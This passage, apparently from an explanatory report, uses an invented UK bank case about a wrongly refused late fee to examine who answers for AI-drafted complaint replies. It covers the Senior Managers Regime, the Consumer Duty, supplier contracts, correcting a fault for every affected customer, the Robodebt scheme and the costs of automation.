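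The two approaches may be easier to reconcile than they look, because Liang asked a general tool about somebody else's university, whereas Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares through a channel the airline had provided. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on a law journal's website at Syracuse University, applies the idea of apparent authority, so that a chatbot's authority depends on what the business led its customers to believe it could do. A chatbot that the bank uses to settle complaints would appear to have authority to offer Ms Hale £50, but probably not to cancel her mortgage.

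### Personal duties at a UK bank

UK financial regulation makes named people answer for how a bank is run, whereas a court usually needs only to decide whether the bank must pay. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can fine or ban that manager, provided it can show they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The FCA's complaints rules also require one senior person to oversee the firm's compliance with them.

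The Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Once its analyst had confirmed the late-transfer fault on 17 June, the bank could foresee that replies written without the transfer log would wrong more customers. The refusal it sent Ms Hale the next day is therefore harder to defend than one sent a week earlier. She cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but she can take the refusal to the ombudsman.

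In his July 2026 review, Mills found that the regulatory framework "remains sound" and that the Senior Managers Regime still applies to AI. No firm that responded wanted the regime's model of accountability to change, though many were considering how to comply as they automate more. Firms have an interest in keeping rules they already know, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the rules will work. Mills also warned that accountability becomes harder to trace as AI systems act more independently, especially when models change and firms rely more on suppliers and outside AI agents.

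A manager cannot read 12,000 replies, so she would have to show "reasonable steps" in other ways, such as having the system tested after each update, reading the audit results, and giving someone the power to stop it. Her defence would be weaker if she relied on handlers to catch errors after tests with planted errors had shown that they caught only 40%. No rule yet specifies how much testing is enough.

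The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists seven recommendations for the regulator's board to consider, including monitoring the move to autonomous models and adapting the rules. Neither the recommendations nor the FCA's October examples of good and poor practice impose new requirements, so for now senior managers have to decide for themselves how general duties apply to particular systems.

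### When a supplier runs the system

A UK financial firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations. If the supplier's model writes a wrong refusal, Ms Hale still complains to the bank, and the bank must explain the refusal to the ombudsman. How the bank and its supplier should share the cost is less settled, as Legal 500 notes, and depends largely on their contract.

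| What the bank must be able to do | What the contract should secure |
|---|---|
| Explain one reply | The inputs, outputs and model version for each case, kept for as long as the bank's own records |
| Test a change before customers are affected | Notice of updates, with time to test them |
| Stop wrong replies the same day | A switch that the bank controls, for one kind of reply or all of them |
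| Find everyone affected | A search across cases by model version, data source and type of reply |
| Submit to outside checks | Access for auditors, the FCA and the ombudsman |
| Change supplier | Return of the records if the contract ends or the supplier fails |

The contract should also include an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover losses it causes. But an indemnity only reimburses the bank after a loss. If the supplier caps it at £10,000 and a fault costs the bank £15,000 in refunds, the bank still owes customers the full £15,000 and can't send them to the supplier for the rest.

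A small lender may not get all these terms, because it has little influence over the developer of a leading model. Mills expects AI to create significant dependencies on suppliers with market power over firms' core capabilities. The lender can still store its own copy of everything it sends to the model and receives back. If it also cannot control when the model changes, it should not use that model for refusals.

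### Correcting a fault for everyone it affected

Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a wrong answer may require a firm to investigate, find other affected users and remedy the harm, even if the chatbot had no power to bind the firm. At the invented bank, this would involve much more than refunding Ms Hale.

The bank first has to confirm two faults. The software change at the start of June delayed 1,000 transfers and led to 600 late fees. The drafting system also never searches the transfer log, so it would have given wrong answers about any late payment the bank had caused, including payments before June.

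The bank should then suspend automated replies about late fees on 17 June and withdraw every unsent draft on the subject. Handlers would take these complaints until the system can search the log. The bank normally gets about 40 a week, which at £12 each would cost about £480. A bad week with 63 complaints would cost only £756.

Next, the bank has to find everyone affected, which requires two searches. The first is of the transfer log, to find the 600 customers who paid a fee. A search of that week's complaints would find only 24 of them. The second is of the case records, to find replies that the system wrote without opening the log. If the system has sent 120 of these automated replies a month since the start of March, there would be 480 to check by the end of June, which would take 40 hours at five minutes each. The bank also has to check the drafts that handlers approved.

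It should reopen the cases it got wrong without waiting for customers to challenge them. Each of the 14 customers who received an automated explanation should get a letter that admits the answer was wrong, explains why, and gives the right one. Ms Hale should get the same letter in June, months before she would otherwise complain to the ombudsman.

Refunding all 600 fees costs £15,000. The bank should pay the money straight into customers' accounts. If it asked for claim forms and only 30% of customers sent one, the other 420 would go without the £10,500 they are owed in total. Some will have lost more than £25, so the bank also has to correct any late-payment marks and invite customers to report other losses. It also needs to write to the 400 customers whose transfers were late but who paid no fee, because one of them may have missed a rent payment.

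Finally, somebody has to report the result to the senior manager in charge, and to the FCA if it would reasonably expect to know. The report should state how many of the 600 affected customers the bank has paid, how many it cannot trace, and what it will do about them, because a statement that "all affected customers have been contacted" is hard to check. An auditor can then compare the list of payments with the transfer log.

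### Robodebt: winning the case without changing the rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when an organisation loses individual cases but does not correct the rule behind them. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits with no earnings in the second, would appear to have earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. Unless they could prove otherwise, they might receive a demand for money they did not owe.

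From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some of these debts because averaging could not prove that they existed. The government did not appeal those decisions and continued to use averaging against other people. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it announced A$721 million in refunds. In July 2023 the royal commission into the scheme found that it was neither fair nor legal.

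People who won at the tribunal got the right result, but each success was treated as an exception. The same could happen at the bank if the ombudsman ordered a refund for Ms Hale and a handler simply paid it and closed the file. To prevent this, every successful challenge should go to someone who can change the system. That person should record within a fixed time whether the same error could affect others and what they have done about it.

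Air Canada made the opposite mistake. It proposed to update its chatbot for future customers but refused to refund the customer it had misled.

### What the complainant can do

A complainant can contest an automated decision only if she knows there was one, so her other data protection rights depend on the bank telling her. Ms Hale learns almost nothing from a footer on every letter that reads "we may use AI". She would know what to challenge if the bank wrote, "Software wrote this decision, and our employee did not check your transfer records", though few banks would want to send that.

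She also has the right to make representations, which means giving her side of the case. If she writes that she gave the instruction on 1 June, someone should check the transfer log. A reply that only thanks her for the information and repeats the late-fee policy would deny her the benefit of that right.

If she contests the outcome, a person with the evidence and the authority to change it has to review it, preferably not the original handler. Running her complaint through the same system again would not be enough. In the earlier example, the system would offer her a refund in 30% of runs without any new evidence, so whether a customer won would depend on luck.

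Unlike these data protection rights, her right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service that the refusal was unfair does not depend on whether a model, a handler or both made the decision. She normally has six months from the bank's final response to do so. An automated reply that only restates policy is not a final response and does not start that period. After eight weeks she can go to the ombudsman even if she has had no final response.

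In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), the service's chief operating officer, warns that people who rely on bad financial advice from an unregulated AI platform are unlikely to be able to get redress through the ombudsman. Ms Hale can complain about the bank if its chatbot wrongly tells her that the fee is valid, but she probably has no equivalent route if a general-purpose chatbot tells her the same thing and she gives up. Mills reports that about 26% of consumers trust such tools for financial advice, with limited awareness that the formal routes to recourse will not apply.

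### Whether automation still pays

An organisation could object that these measures cost more than automation saves. Each complaint that a handler takes over costs the bank £12, so its 12,000 automated replies a month save it up to £144,000. The table compares that saving with invented but plausible costs for the measures. These costs are based on 5% of customers asking for a person, a quarter of the replies refusing a claim or offering less than the customer asked for, and staff time costing £30 an hour.

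| Monthly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| A handler for 600 customers who ask for one | £7,200 |
| A handler for 3,000 refusals and reduced offers | £36,000 |
| Checking risk flags, 98 hours | £2,940 |
| Auditing 300 replies, 25 hours | £750 |
| Records, testing and supplier terms | £20,000 |
| Total | £66,890 |

The bank keeps about £77,000 of its £144,000 saving, so meeting the duties costs nearly half the saving but leaves a good reason to automate. The bank would have some of these costs even without AI, because it would still have to investigate complaints, keep records and repay customers it had wronged. The £15,000 in late fees belonged to the customers, so it is not a cost of accountability.

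The objection is stronger for a small organisation. The costs in the last two rows barely fall with volume, because an audit needs about as many replies for a small firm as for a large one, and the small firm must still keep the records. On these figures, automated replies pay for themselves only above about 2,500 a month. A lender that sends 200 a month would spend more than £21,000 to save £2,400. It could share the fixed costs with other lenders through a common supplier, or use software only for acknowledgements and have its staff answer the complaints.
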